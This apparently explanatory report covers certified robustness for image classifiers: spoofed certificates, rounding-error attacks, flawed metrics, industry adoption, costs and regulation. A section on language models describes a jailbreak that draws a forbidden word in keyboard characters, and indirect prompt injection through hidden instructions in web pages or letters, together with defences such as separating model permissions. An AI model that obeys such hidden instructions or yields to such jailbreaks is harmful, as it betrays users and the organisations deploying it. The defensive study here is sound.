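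As images get larger, a fixed ℓ2 radius covers a smaller change to each value when all the values change. For a 224 by 224 colour image, a radius of 0.5 covers a third of one brightness level, which is less than an 8-bit image file can record. An attacker who changes every value by one level is therefore outside the certified region. Even a radius of 3.0, which Cohen and colleagues certified for only 12% of ImageNet test images, covers slightly less than 2 levels.

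Cullen and colleagues prove a general version. An ℓp certificate of radius r guarantees an ℓq radius of

min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) × r,

and setting p = 2 and q = ∞ gives the formula above. In the opposite direction, from ℓ∞ to ℓ2, the number carries over unchanged, but it then covers very little. An ℓ∞ certificate of 0.031 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.031, because an ℓ2 attacker may spend the whole budget on one value.

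These conversions are worst-case, and a model may resist larger changes than its certificate guarantees. In practice, buyers may compare the numbers alone, but they cannot rank one vendor's "certified at 0.5" against another's "certified at 0.031" without knowing the distance measure and the image size. Cullen and colleagues add that even a radius in known units needs context, because a distance of 2 from a given input may include all the other samples in one dataset and none in another.

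### Spoofed certificates

Ordinary attacks look for the smallest change that alters the answer, so the altered input ends up right beside the boundary between two classes. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) points out that such an input would have a certified radius of zero, which would probably trigger an inspection. Cullen and colleagues mention that a deployer could therefore try to catch attacks by distrusting small radii, but they call this a heuristic with no theoretical backing, and experiments on spoofed certificates show how it fails.

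A spoofed certificate is a valid certificate for a wrong answer that an attacker has induced. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) was the first paper to produce them systematically. Its Shadow Attack pushes an image far enough past the decision boundary into a wrong class that noisy copies of the image also get the wrong label. The attack allows changes that are large in ℓ2 distance, but favours smooth ones that roughly preserve the colour balance. In one case, a smoothed classifier labelled a black swan as a hook and issued a large certified radius.

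The attack succeeded against randomised smoothing on every image where the classifier had not abstained. A restricted version that could only lighten or darken pixels succeeded on 98.5%. The table gives the average certified radius for natural and attacked images.

| Dataset | Noise level σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
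| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, treating a large radius as a sign that an image could be trusted would have favoured the attacked images at every noise level. On ImageNet, the attacked images had clearly smaller radii at the two higher noise levels, although Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked radii were larger on average throughout. The ImageNet figures may understate what an attacker could do, because they tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes to save computation.

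The problem is not peculiar to smoothing. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a method built on interval bounds. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, these networks gave a correct and certified answer on about 28% of natural images. On attacked images, they gave a wrong and certified answer about 33% of the time. (For the smaller budget of 2/255 the paper is inconsistent. Its table implies that the attack succeeded on nearly half of the images, while the text puts the figure at roughly 15%.)

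Ghiasi and colleagues stress that the certificates remain technically correct. Each one guarantees that no small change to the attacked image would alter the answer, but the attacker had already made a large change to produce that image.

Shadow Attack's changes are large enough that a person might notice them. Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, asked whether a subtler change could also get a wrong label certified. Their attack changes only the parts of the picture that matter most to the model and follows the outlines of objects. They tested it on ImageNet against a single smoothed network, an ensemble of three, and DensePure, which uses a diffusion model to remove noise from each copy before classifying it. For each noise level they used 100 images that the smoothed model had classified correctly and certified,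 and allowed ℓ2 changes of between 2 and 10.

In one example from Vo and colleagues, the original image had a certified radius of 0.40. Shadow Attack needed a change of size 13.28 to get a spoofed radius of 1.14, while the new attack got 1.23 with a change of size 4. The researchers classified 1,000 noisy copies per certificate, and 1.23 is the largest radius that a unanimous vote of 1,000 can support at σ = 0.5, so it appears that every copy received the wrong label.

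In a 224 by 224 colour image, a change of size 4 may not be visible, even though it is ten times the certified radius of 0.40. It shifts each colour value by 2.6 brightness levels if spread evenly over the whole image, and by about 5 if confined to a quarter of it.

The success rates depend on what counts as success. In the untargeted experiments, where any wrong answer would do, the attack succeeded against the ensemble nearly 100% of the time at the lowest noise level, compared with about 40% for Shadow Attack. But according to the appendix, these rates include every image that the defence did not certify under its original label, so they seem to include abstentions as well as spoofed certificates. The targeted experiments measure spoofing more directly, because they count only images certified as a class the attacker chose in advance. In those experiments, the attack succeeded against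 the ensemble more than 80% of the time at the lowest noise level, compared with just over 20% for Shadow Attack.

More noise made targeted spoofing much harder. In a test on 20 images against the ensemble at σ = 0.5, the attack never produced the chosen class with a change of size 2, and produced it for 30% of images with a change of size 10. Failed attempts could still make the system abstain. Against the single network at the same noise level, a change of size 2 caused abstention on 84% of images. A deployer who sends abstentions to human reviewers would have needed people to check all of those images.

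DensePure was the most resistant of the three, though the attack still succeeded 30% to 100% of the time in the untargeted experiments, depending on the settings. Paul Montague co-wrote both this paper and the one by Cullen and colleagues, so this paper's evidence is not entirely independent of their argument. Ghiasi and colleagues, a separate group, had reached a similar conclusion five years earlier.

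All of these experiments assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model and the noise level. A fraudster facing a benefits agency's private system would find spoofing harder. But certification was supposed to protect against white-box attackers too, and here it does so only for changes smaller than the ones that worked. Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers who can see certificates can use them to guide their search.

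### Proofs that fail on real computers

Spoofed certificates are true, but rounding errors can make a certificate false, even when the method behind it uses no random sampling. The mathematics of certificates uses real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, while computers store a limited number of them. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds a true radius of 0.49999999 to 0.5, and an adversarial example that the certificate rules out may lie between the two.

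Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for such examples in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*. (Rubinstein also co-wrote Cullen and colleagues' paper.) Their method first finds the direction of the nearest input that gets a different answer, then tests many neighbouring floating-point values at the edge of the computed radius. Standard attacks miss these points because the violations may be as small as the thirteenth decimal place.

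The search was scored in two ways, because a computer may also misjudge the size of the alteration. Under the lenient rule, an alteration counts if its size, as ordinary software computes it, falls within the computed radius. By this rule, the search found violations for more than 50% of inputs on randomly generated linear classifiers. The rate reached 23% on a linear classifier for handwritten digits and 15% on a small neural network for the same task. Under the strict rule, a guaranteed upper bound on the alteration's true size must fall within the radius. The success rates were lower under this rule but still above zero, whereas a sound certificate would allow no violations.

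Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is not a general fix, because the accumulated rounding error grows with the number of features and operations. The errors they exploited ranged from 10⁻¹³ to 10³, and in some cases they could still attack a certificate after subtracting 0.1 from its radius. They instead propose computing with intervals that always round outwards, so the reported radius can never exceed the true one. A programmer can add this to an existing certifier without redesigning the method.

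For most deployers, rounding error is a smaller danger than spoofing. An attacker who can alter an image by 0.49999999 can usually alter it by 0.51 as well, and the certificate doesn't cover a change of that size. Rounding matters more when somebody treats a certificate as a strict proof, for example in a safety case that adds no margin. It also weakens the claim that deterministic certifiers never issue false certificates. With randomised smoothing, the permitted error rate is at least stated in advance, but few people would think to ask for a bound on rounding error.

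Cullen and colleagues therefore argue that certification code should be treated as security software. They recommend following the example of OpenDP, an open-source library for differential privacy (a way of publishing statistics while limiting what they reveal about any individual). Its developers check both the code and the proofs behind it.

### A misleading average

People who compare methods usually look at summary scores rather than single certificates. For randomised smoothing, the usual score has been the average certified radius, which is the mean of the certified radii over a test set, with wrong answers counted as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should abandon it.

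A classifier that always returns the same class can provably reach any average certified radius, however large, if it votes on enough noisy copies of each input. Its vote is always unanimous, and each additional copy in a unanimous vote supports a slightly larger radius, without limit. Inputs from other classes count as zero, but the very large radii on the one class it gets right make up for them in the average.

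Sun and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always returns the same class, so it is right on half the inputs. The other returns the correct class on 90% of the noisy copies of every input, so its majority vote is always right. The table shows their average certified radii as the number of copies increases.

| Noisy copies per input | Always the same class | Right on every input |
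|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking flips twice as the number of copies changes, though the classifiers stay the same. Above 200 copies, the constant classifier always scores higher. At the standard 100,000 copies it scores about 1.9, while the other cannot exceed 1.28.

Improvements also affect the score very unevenly. Raising the share of correct votes on an input from 99% to 99.9% increases its radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ, which adds as much to the average as raising another input's share from 0% to 76%. An input contributes nothing if fewer than half of its noisy copies get the right label, so researchers seeking a higher score have little reason to work on it.

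This preference seems to have shaped the field. Sun and colleagues surveyed thirteen papers on smoothing at leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten customised the model and claimed the best results to date, and seven of those based the claim on average certified radius alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius. To test whether the score could be gamed, they built a training method that discards difficult inputs and concentrates on easy ones. It achieved the highest average certified radius yet reported on CIFAR-10. The figures below are for σ = 0.5, and the last four columns each give the percentage of test images that a method classified correctly and certified at a given radius.

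| Training method | Average certified radius | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 |
| CAT-RS, the best earlier method | 0.757 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 38.5 |
| Discarding difficult inputs | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 |

A deployer who chose by average radius would take the last method. Plain noise would serve better against attackers who could manage changes of only 0.25, and it also gets 9 percentage points more of the unaltered images right. If attackers could manage changes of 1.0, the last method would be much better. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that newer training methods have made real progress at large radii, but they object that a single average hides the accuracy lost at small radii and on unaltered images.

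A face recognition model can have a high average certified radius even if it never learns certain difficult faces. If a benefits office used such a model to check identity, the same claimants would be rejected or referred for review each time they applied. The average would not reveal this, because slightly larger radii for everyone else would keep it high.

Sun and colleagues recommend instead reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius and the full distribution of vote shares. Verified robust accuracy at a budget the deployer chooses is much the same measure. That figure still comes from a benchmark, and Cullen and colleagues caution that results on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet may not carry over to a deployer's own data. They also find few comparisons of running time and memory across families of certifiers. The VNN-COMP verification competition makes such comparisons, but only for interval-bound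 methods.

### How people read "guaranteed"

Cullen and colleagues worry more broadly that terms such as "certified defence" and "guarantee" suggest blanket protection. A deployer who believes in that protection may see no need for other security measures. The certificate could then leave the system less secure than before, even if the proof is sound. They call this "security theater".

They consider two objections. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They accept this but think complacency will probably cancel the benefit. The second is that certificates are currently meant for specialists, who can be expected to know their limits. They answer that specialists report to managers and clients who do not know them, and that this gap in understanding will widen as the tools spread.

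Not all of the literature oversells certificates. AIhub's *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020), an explainer about a related defence, states plainly that researchers cannot guarantee a correct output, only one that stays constant within the radius, and only with high probability. But Mangal and colleagues' theorem shows how easily even a careful paper can omit the condition from a short statement.

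These researchers have not established whether deployers and caseworkers misread certificates. Cullen and colleagues cite no study of how people interpret them, and the papers on spoofing, rounding and average radius report none. In the only experiment with human participants, Vo and colleagues asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to choose the more natural of two attacked images. The workers preferred images from the paper's new attack to Shadow Attack's 74% of the time at the smallest change and 62% at the largest. Because they compared two attacked images, the result does not establish that they would have missed either one beside the original.

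The prediction that certificates breed complacency is plausible but untested. Cullen and colleagues suggest following the example of differential privacy, where researchers have studied how people's expectations of privacy shape their behaviour and how clearer explanations affect their confidence. A similar study of certificates would be cheap to run. Researchers could show one group of caseworkers a face match marked "certified, radius 0.5" and ask how likely the match is to be right and the photograph to be genuine. They could ask a second group the same questions about the same match, but with an explanation of the certificate: if somebody altered this photograph by less than the stated amount, the original would have received the same answer, which may still be wrong.

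## Are certificates used in practice, and do laws and standards ask for them?

Certificates are probably rare in practice, because few organisations seem to defend their models against adversarial attack at all. Nobody appears to have counted the certificates in deployed systems, but several groups of researchers have asked practitioners how they secure machine learning.

### What practitioners report

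The most detailed answers come from *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), for which a team at Microsoft interviewed a model developer and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Three organisations gave no satisfactory answer about their defences. Of the other 25, only three secured their machine learning systems, and 22 said they lacked the right tools. Certifying a model is one way of securing it, so at most three of the 25 could have been using certificates.

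Only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it. Industry as a whole is probably less prepared than this sample, because cybersecurity firms were the largest group and the researchers chose organisations with fairly mature machine learning.

The interviewers also asked which single attack would hurt the organisation most. Ten respondents named poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, six named theft of the model, and two named adversarial examples, which are deliberately altered inputs. A robustness certificate for altered inputs therefore addresses a threat that very few of these organisations put first. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025), a literature review, similarly finds that most research on attacks concerns altered inputs, while practitioners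 worry more about poisoning and theft.

It was also unclear who was responsible for security. Ten of the 28 organisations rented their models from a cloud provider, and only two built their systems from scratch. Many security analysts assumed that the algorithms in popular software libraries were already secure against manipulation, and one respondent expected the cloud provider to handle it. But one engineer asked for something close to what certification research offers. The engineer did not expect any system to be immune to spoofing, and wanted to know its expected performance, failure modes and worst possible outcome.

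Studies with larger samples found similar results. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and found that the number of defences an organisation had in place depended on whether it had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. Spending money this way is sensible if organisations can judge their own exposure, but it is doubtful that they can. Appel reports that attacks are much more frequent than many practitioners realise. She also cites a study by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the researchers listed.

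The most recent survey is too small to support firm conclusions. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, questioned 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a conference in 2023. People with a background in cybersecurity were more likely to be concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. The p-values for the two cybersecurity links were 0.017 and 0.035, and neither would pass a threshold corrected for the six links the researchers tested (0.05 divided by 6, or about 0.008). The finding does fit earlier interviews with 21 practitioners by Mink and colleagues. According to Kakkad and colleagues' summary, those interviews showed that a main obstacle was that people had never come across the subject or its tools.

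### When does a robust model pay for itself?

Low adoption may reflect ignorance or a reasonable decision. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies have no immediate need for robust models, because attacks are unlikely or cheaper protections exist outside the model.

Their case starts from a simple comparison. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a share p of its inputs are attacks, and a robust model loses z in accuracy. To favour robustness, they assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model stops all of them. Attacks then cost the ordinary model a share A × p of its right answers, and robustness costs the other model a share z. If all errors are equally expensive, the two break even when

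z = A × p.

With A = 0.95 and p = 0.01, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. Few robust models come that close to an ordinary model's accuracy. Raff and colleagues also say that robustness helps most when the ordinary model is inaccurate, but their formula implies the opposite, because an accurate model makes more correct predictions that an attacker could change.

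The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs. Raff and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a loan. A customer who receives one by mistake may repay it, or a court may compel repayment, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. If an error caused by an attacker costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the same accounting gives a break-even point of

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp).

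With k = 100 and the other figures unchanged, the robust model could lose up to 48 percentage points of accuracy and still be the cheaper choice. A company therefore needs reasonable estimates of both p and k before it can use this argument for or against the robust model. Random audits help to estimate p, because the share of wrong answers in a random sample that staff have carefully checked limits how many attacks can have succeeded.

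A robust model also costs more to train. Suppose z is 0.5 percentage points, p is 1% and every error costs 10 dollars. The robust model then saves 4.5 cents per prediction, so it takes about 2.2 million predictions to recover an extra training cost of 100,000 dollars. Raff and colleagues, citing work from 2018, estimate that robust training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times the computation of ordinary training. That seems high, because adversarial training commonly uses ten attack steps per update and so takes about eleven times the computation for the same network and number of updates.

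A more serious weakness is that the formula treats p as fixed. Attackers respond to incentives, so a model that is easy to fool may attract few attacks until somebody discovers the flaw, and then many. Raff and colleagues partly allow for this, since they expect adversarial attacks to become the easiest way to break in as companies improve their ordinary security. They want every company to include robustness in its long-term plans.

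They also rate combinations of attack and attacker knowledge by how realistic they are for an average company. They rate altering inputs as realistic for black-box and grey-box attackers but impractical for white-box attackers, because someone with full knowledge of a system usually has easier ways to do harm. For example, a person who has broken into a hospital's network can edit a patient's record instead of perturbing a scan. These ratings are based on the researchers' own judgement, not on attack statistics. If they are right, a certificate's guarantee against fully informed attackers is less useful to an average company than it appears in the research literature.

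Much of their advice concerns the system around the model. A company can require a registered account or a payment card before anyone can query the model, add human-written rules, or retrain regularly so that attacks go out of date. In one of their case studies, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face recognition check, and obtained $77 million. The suggested remedy is to register people in person and give them a cryptographic key. This would have been more useful than a certificate, because a deepfake of someone else's face lies far outside any certified radius.

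Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, which may face attackers backed by another state, for banks, and for successful suppliers whose models their customers build into other products. Robust methods are also worthwhile if attackers have already stolen a model or its data, or can study a product on their own computers, as they can with antivirus software. The benefits agency is one of the exceptions because it is a government body with money to lose. They advise such bodies to assess the risk to each model, make the most exposed ones robust, and change the surrounding procedures.

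### Accuracy, time and size

An agency that decides to pay for robustness must still choose between an empirical defence and a certified one. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) allows a direct comparison. De Palma trained one network adversarially, then trained a second of the same design with interval bounds while encouraging it to imitate the first network's internal features. The imitation raised both accuracy and verified robust accuracy on most benchmarks, compared with the same certified training without it.

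The table gives percentages of test images at an ℓ∞ budget. AutoAttack is a standard collection of attacks, and TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Benchmark and budget | Certified training: unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Certified | Adversarial training: unaltered images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 64.4 | 88.2 | 73.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.2 | 36.4 | 35.1 | 78.2 | 41.6 |
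| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.9 | 32.3 | 27.6 | 47.2 | 34.2 |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, 1/255 | 28.6 | 18.4 | 14.1 | 40.3 | 25.3 |

On every benchmark, the adversarially trained network was more accurate than the one with certified training, both on unaltered images and under attack. A deployer who chooses certified training gets a network that is less accurate on unaltered images and slightly less accurate under current attacks, but in return has a useful proven minimum for its robust accuracy. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the true robust accuracy of the network with certified training lies between 64.4% and 70.6%. For the adversarially trained network, the certifier could prove only 1.2% on a sample of 500 images, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 73%.

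The value of the proof depends on how likely a better attack is. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the certified network is 23 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the uncertified one. If errors on attacked and unaltered images are equally harmful, then by the break-even formula attacks would have to make up about 29% of all inputs to justify that loss, even if the certified network stopped every attack and the uncertified network stopped none.

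The networks were also small, with seven layers, and the certifier could run for up to 600 seconds on each image. At that limit, checking the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would take 69 days on one machine. No benefits office could routinely spend ten minutes of computation on each claimant's photograph. Vassilev and colleagues also point out that formal verification tools can handle only a limited set of mathematical operations, which is a further obstacle to using them.

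Methods for the ℓ2 distance scale better. At a radius of 0.14, the best Lipschitz network of 2023 had a verified robust accuracy of 35.0% on ImageNet. LipNeXt has since reached 40.3% with a billion parameters, and doubling its size raised this only to 41.2%. Randomised smoothing reaches 56.1% at the same radius with a standard network, but it needs 2,000 model runs per image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports these figures and proposes a way to reduce the number of runs.

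### Cheaper certificates with a weaker guarantee

The method replaces most of the certification work with a quick test that serves as a proxy for the full certificate.

1. Before deployment, the developer collects a few hundred unlabelled inputs and runs the full smoothing certificate on each.
2. The developer adds noise to each input once and records how confident the model is in its answer. A false approval is only possible on an input that the full certificate rejected. The developer therefore sets the lowest confidence threshold at which the proxy would approve very few of those.
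3. In use, the program chooses a label by majority vote over 50 noisy copies. It then runs the model on one more noisy copy and approves the label if the confidence is above the threshold.

The aim is that, averaged over future inputs, the proxy approves an answer that an attacker has changed at most 5% of the time. The calibration inputs are unaltered, so the developer has to meet a stricter limit on them to allow for the attacker's influence. The bound is the familiar one from smoothing. For a tolerance α, radius r and noise level σ, the limit is

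Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

With α = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, the limit is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14 and 0.4% at a radius of 0.5. At 0.75 it falls to 0.08%, or fewer than one input in a thousand. A calibration set of 500 inputs is too small to establish a rate that low, which is presumably why Zargarbashi and colleagues report no result for the standard version at that radius.

At small radii, the savings are large. The table shows the results for ImageNet at a radius of 0.14.

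| Method | Model runs per image | Images approved |
|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing | 2,000 | 70.1% |
| Proxy alone | 51 | 56.1% |
| Proxy, with full smoothing when it rejects | 829 | 72.4% |

If a cloud provider charged a tenth of a cent per run, a certified answer would cost 2 dollars with full smoothing and about 5 cents with the proxy alone. But the proxy approved correct answers for 48.5% of images, compared with 56.1% for full smoothing. The combined method approves slightly more images than full smoothing because some of the proxy's approvals lack a proof. At a radius of 0.5, the proxy alone approved 29% of images, compared with 55% for full smoothing.

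The saving comes from giving up the guarantee for each input. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the error rate may exceed 5% for a particular class or group of people, and that the guarantee depends on future unaltered inputs resembling the calibration set. It also assumes that an attacker alters inputs but does not choose which ones to alter. That assumption would often fail in a benefits office, because a fraudster with a collection of stolen photographs can try all of them, and at an error rate of 5% one in twenty may get through.

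The researchers suggest using the method where some errors are tolerable, such as in auditing large datasets, monitoring, or deciding which inputs to certify in full. It makes most sense for these uses and less for individual decisions, since a caseworker deciding on one claimant needs a guarantee about that claimant's photograph.

### Language models and agents

Certificates exist for text, but they cover narrow tasks. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a language model that sorts news articles into four topics. An attacker may insert, delete or replace a few tokens (words or pieces of words). The table shows the share of articles that the model classified correctly and the smoothing certificate covered.

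| Tokens the attacker may edit | Correct and certified |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91.0% |
| 1 | 84.7% |
| 2 | 75.2% |
| 3 | 60.3% |
| 4 | 38.2% |
| 5 | 14.5% |

A spammer who swaps two words might stay within this budget, but one who adds a sentence will not. The number of edits is also a poor measure of meaning, since changing one word can reverse what a sentence means, while a paraphrase takes dozens of edits and keeps the meaning the same. The measure suits topic labels better, because a few edits rarely change what an article is about.

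A chatbot is much harder to certify than a classifier. It produces open-ended text, and two replies can differ in every word yet mean the same thing, so it is unclear what it would mean for the answer to stay constant. Running a large model 2,000 times for each reply would also take a huge amount of computation. Dangerous inputs are also seldom small alterations of harmless ones. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which the user draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, and the chatbot answers a request that it refuses in plain English.

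Vassilev and colleagues also cite two theoretical limits. The first is that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it, so training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it leaves the model open to attack. The second is that no model-based detector can stop every forbidden output. They still consider testing worthwhile because it can make attacks so hard that most attackers won't try, but they suggest that organisations with much at stake may need measures beyond testing.

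One such measure is to limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds. This matters most for agents, which are systems in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or an email account. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads, which is called indirect prompt injection. Since no current defence stops all such attacks, Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume some will succeed. Designers can give different models different permissions, or let a model access untrusted material only through a narrow, well-defined interface.

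The benefits office could use one model to read letters from claimants and another to update case files. The first would have no access to the files and could pass on only a date, an amount and a category from a fixed list. Hidden instructions in a letter could make the first model pass on a wrong amount, but they could not make the second model send the files to a stranger, because they would never reach it.

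Microsoft's Security Response Center recommends isolating untrusted inputs and using deterministic blocks on outgoing data, according to *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026). These blocks use a fixed rule, rather than a model's judgement, to determine what may leave the system.

A restriction on permissions limits the system's actions for any input, as long as the software enforces it correctly, whereas a robustness certificate covers the model's answer and only for small changes to the input. Restricting permissions does not make the answers more reliable, and an agent with few permissions is less useful, but developers can build such restrictions for large language models today.

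### What laws and standards require

The closest thing to a legal duty is Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, the technical measures must include ways to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, and the article names adversarial examples among them. It sets no distance or perturbation budget and does not require a proof. A provider could try to comply with adversarial training, input checks and human review, provided that these suit the risk. (The Act does use the word "certificate", but for a document in which an inspection body confirms that a system meets the legal requirements.)

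The EU postponed these duties in 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as assessing whether someone is eligible for public benefits. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A face matcher that only confirms a claimant's identity would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, because the Act's list of biometric uses excludes such systems.

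The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to select and apply formal methods, which are based on proofs, to assess the robustness of neural networks. The standard is voluntary and does not specify which systems need a proof. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants, in its concept paper on machine learning (2024), to verify that a trained model is stable and robust. Formal methods are one way to do this, but the paper is guidance and is not legally binding.

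The NIST taxonomy is also voluntary, and its introduction states that it has no legal force. Vassilev and colleagues name adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the three most promising defences against altered inputs, and describe the drawbacks of each. They do not recommend an acceptable level of risk, which they think each organisation should decide for each use.

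None of these documents makes a robustness certificate compulsory. Vassilev and colleagues observe that formal methods have long been used in avionics and cryptography, but that their high cost has largely confined them to applications where regulations require them. If the same holds for machine learning, cheaper methods alone may not bring certificates into wide use. A broad legal mandate would still be premature, because certified training reduces accuracy too much and a small radius covers too little. A regulator could more reasonably start by asking providers to disclose which attacks they tested, within what budget, and what they were able to prove.

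Developers have no standard place to publish that information. Appel finds that existing formats for documenting models, such as model cards, leave out security, and that many developers do not use them. In a 2022 study she cites, fewer than half of the models had a card, and fewer than a fifth of the cards had a completed section on risks and limitations. She proposes adding a security section. A developer could use it to report verified robust accuracy together with the distance and budget, which the benefits agency would need to compare two face matchers before buying one.

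## How can a certificate help an attacker?

A certificate guarantees that a model's answer will stay the same for every input within a certain distance of the original. Knowing this distance is useful to attackers as well as defenders. Andrew Cullen's team used it to design an attack in *Et Tu Certifications*, and concluded that publishing certificates can make a model less secure.

### What the radii reveal

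Suppose a system classifies a photograph correctly and certifies the answer at radius 0.5. An attacker looking for a small alteration that produces a wrong answer can skip every alteration smaller than 0.5, because the certificate proves that none of them works. (As Jin and colleagues found, rounding errors can leave a few that do, so the excluded zone is only as reliable as the certifier's arithmetic.)

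The certificate on a wrong answer is more useful to an attacker. Suppose an altered copy at a distance of 2.0 from the photograph gets a wrong answer, and the system certifies that answer at radius 0.6. Every input within 0.6 of the altered copy then gets the same wrong answer, including the one 0.6 back along the straight line to the photograph. The attacker can therefore reduce the alteration from 2.0 to 1.4 and keep the wrong answer. Together, the certificates show that the smallest successful alteration has a size between 0.5 and 1.4.

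The input at 1.4 has its own radius, so the attacker may be able to reduce the alteration again. The radius falls towards zero as the altered input approaches the boundary between the two answers, so an attacker can't have both the smallest possible alteration and a large radius. Attackers who spoof certificates, as Ghiasi and colleagues did, accept a larger alteration to get a large radius on the wrong answer.

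An attacker can use a certified radius to decide how far to move an image, but not which pixels to change. The attack in *Et Tu Certifications* uses the model's gradient to choose them. It also stays with the first wrong class it finds, even if another is closer to the original image.

Defenders can use the same geometry. *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (Cullen et al., 2022) uses certificates at neighbouring inputs to enlarge the certificate at the original input. If the model gives the same answer at a neighbour 0.2 away, and that neighbour has a certified radius of 0.9, the original's radius must be at least 0.7, even if its own certificate covers only 0.5.

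### The certification-aware attack

The team tested smoothed classifiers on MNIST (a benchmark of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They compared their attack with existing ones that do not use certificates. The closest of these was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input along the gradient. For each of the main attacks, the team chose the settings that gave the smallest alterations relative to the certified radius while succeeding on more than 90% of images. If no settings passed 90%, they chose the ones with the highest success rate.

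| Dataset and noise level σ | Success: new attack | Success: PGD | Median alteration: new attack | Median alteration: PGD | Seconds: new attack | Seconds: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.5 | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 | 0.34 | 2.04 |
| MNIST, 1.0 | 97% | 99% | 2.23 | 2.62 | 1.22 | 2.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 96% | 99% | 1.26 | 1.46 | 0.86 | 2.15 |
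| ImageNet, 0.5 | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 | 4.49 | 51.46 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 52% | 91% | 1.43 | 3.42 | 5.21 | 50.49 |

On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the new attack's median alteration was 10% smaller than PGD's, and the attack took about a quarter of the time. The size difference looks much larger on ImageNet, but the new attack failed far more often there. The team also had only enough computing time to choose PGD's settings using 50 ImageNet images, compared with the 500 they aimed for elsewhere.

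The medians cover only successful attacks, so an attack that fails on the most robust images appears to make smaller alterations. The paper also reports a fairer measure, which compares each alteration with the certified radius of the same image. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, the new attack's alterations were typically 2.57 times the radius and PGD's were 2.88 times, a reduction of 11%, compared with 58% by the first measure. At σ = 0.5, the reduction was 27% instead of 44%. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, where the attacks succeeded about equally often, the two measures gave similar reductions (9% and 10%).

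Cullen's team claim that the alteration is 24% smaller on average, after allowing for the radius. Judging by their table, this figure appears to describe only the part of the alteration that exceeds the radius. The whole alteration is about 13% smaller on average across the six settings.

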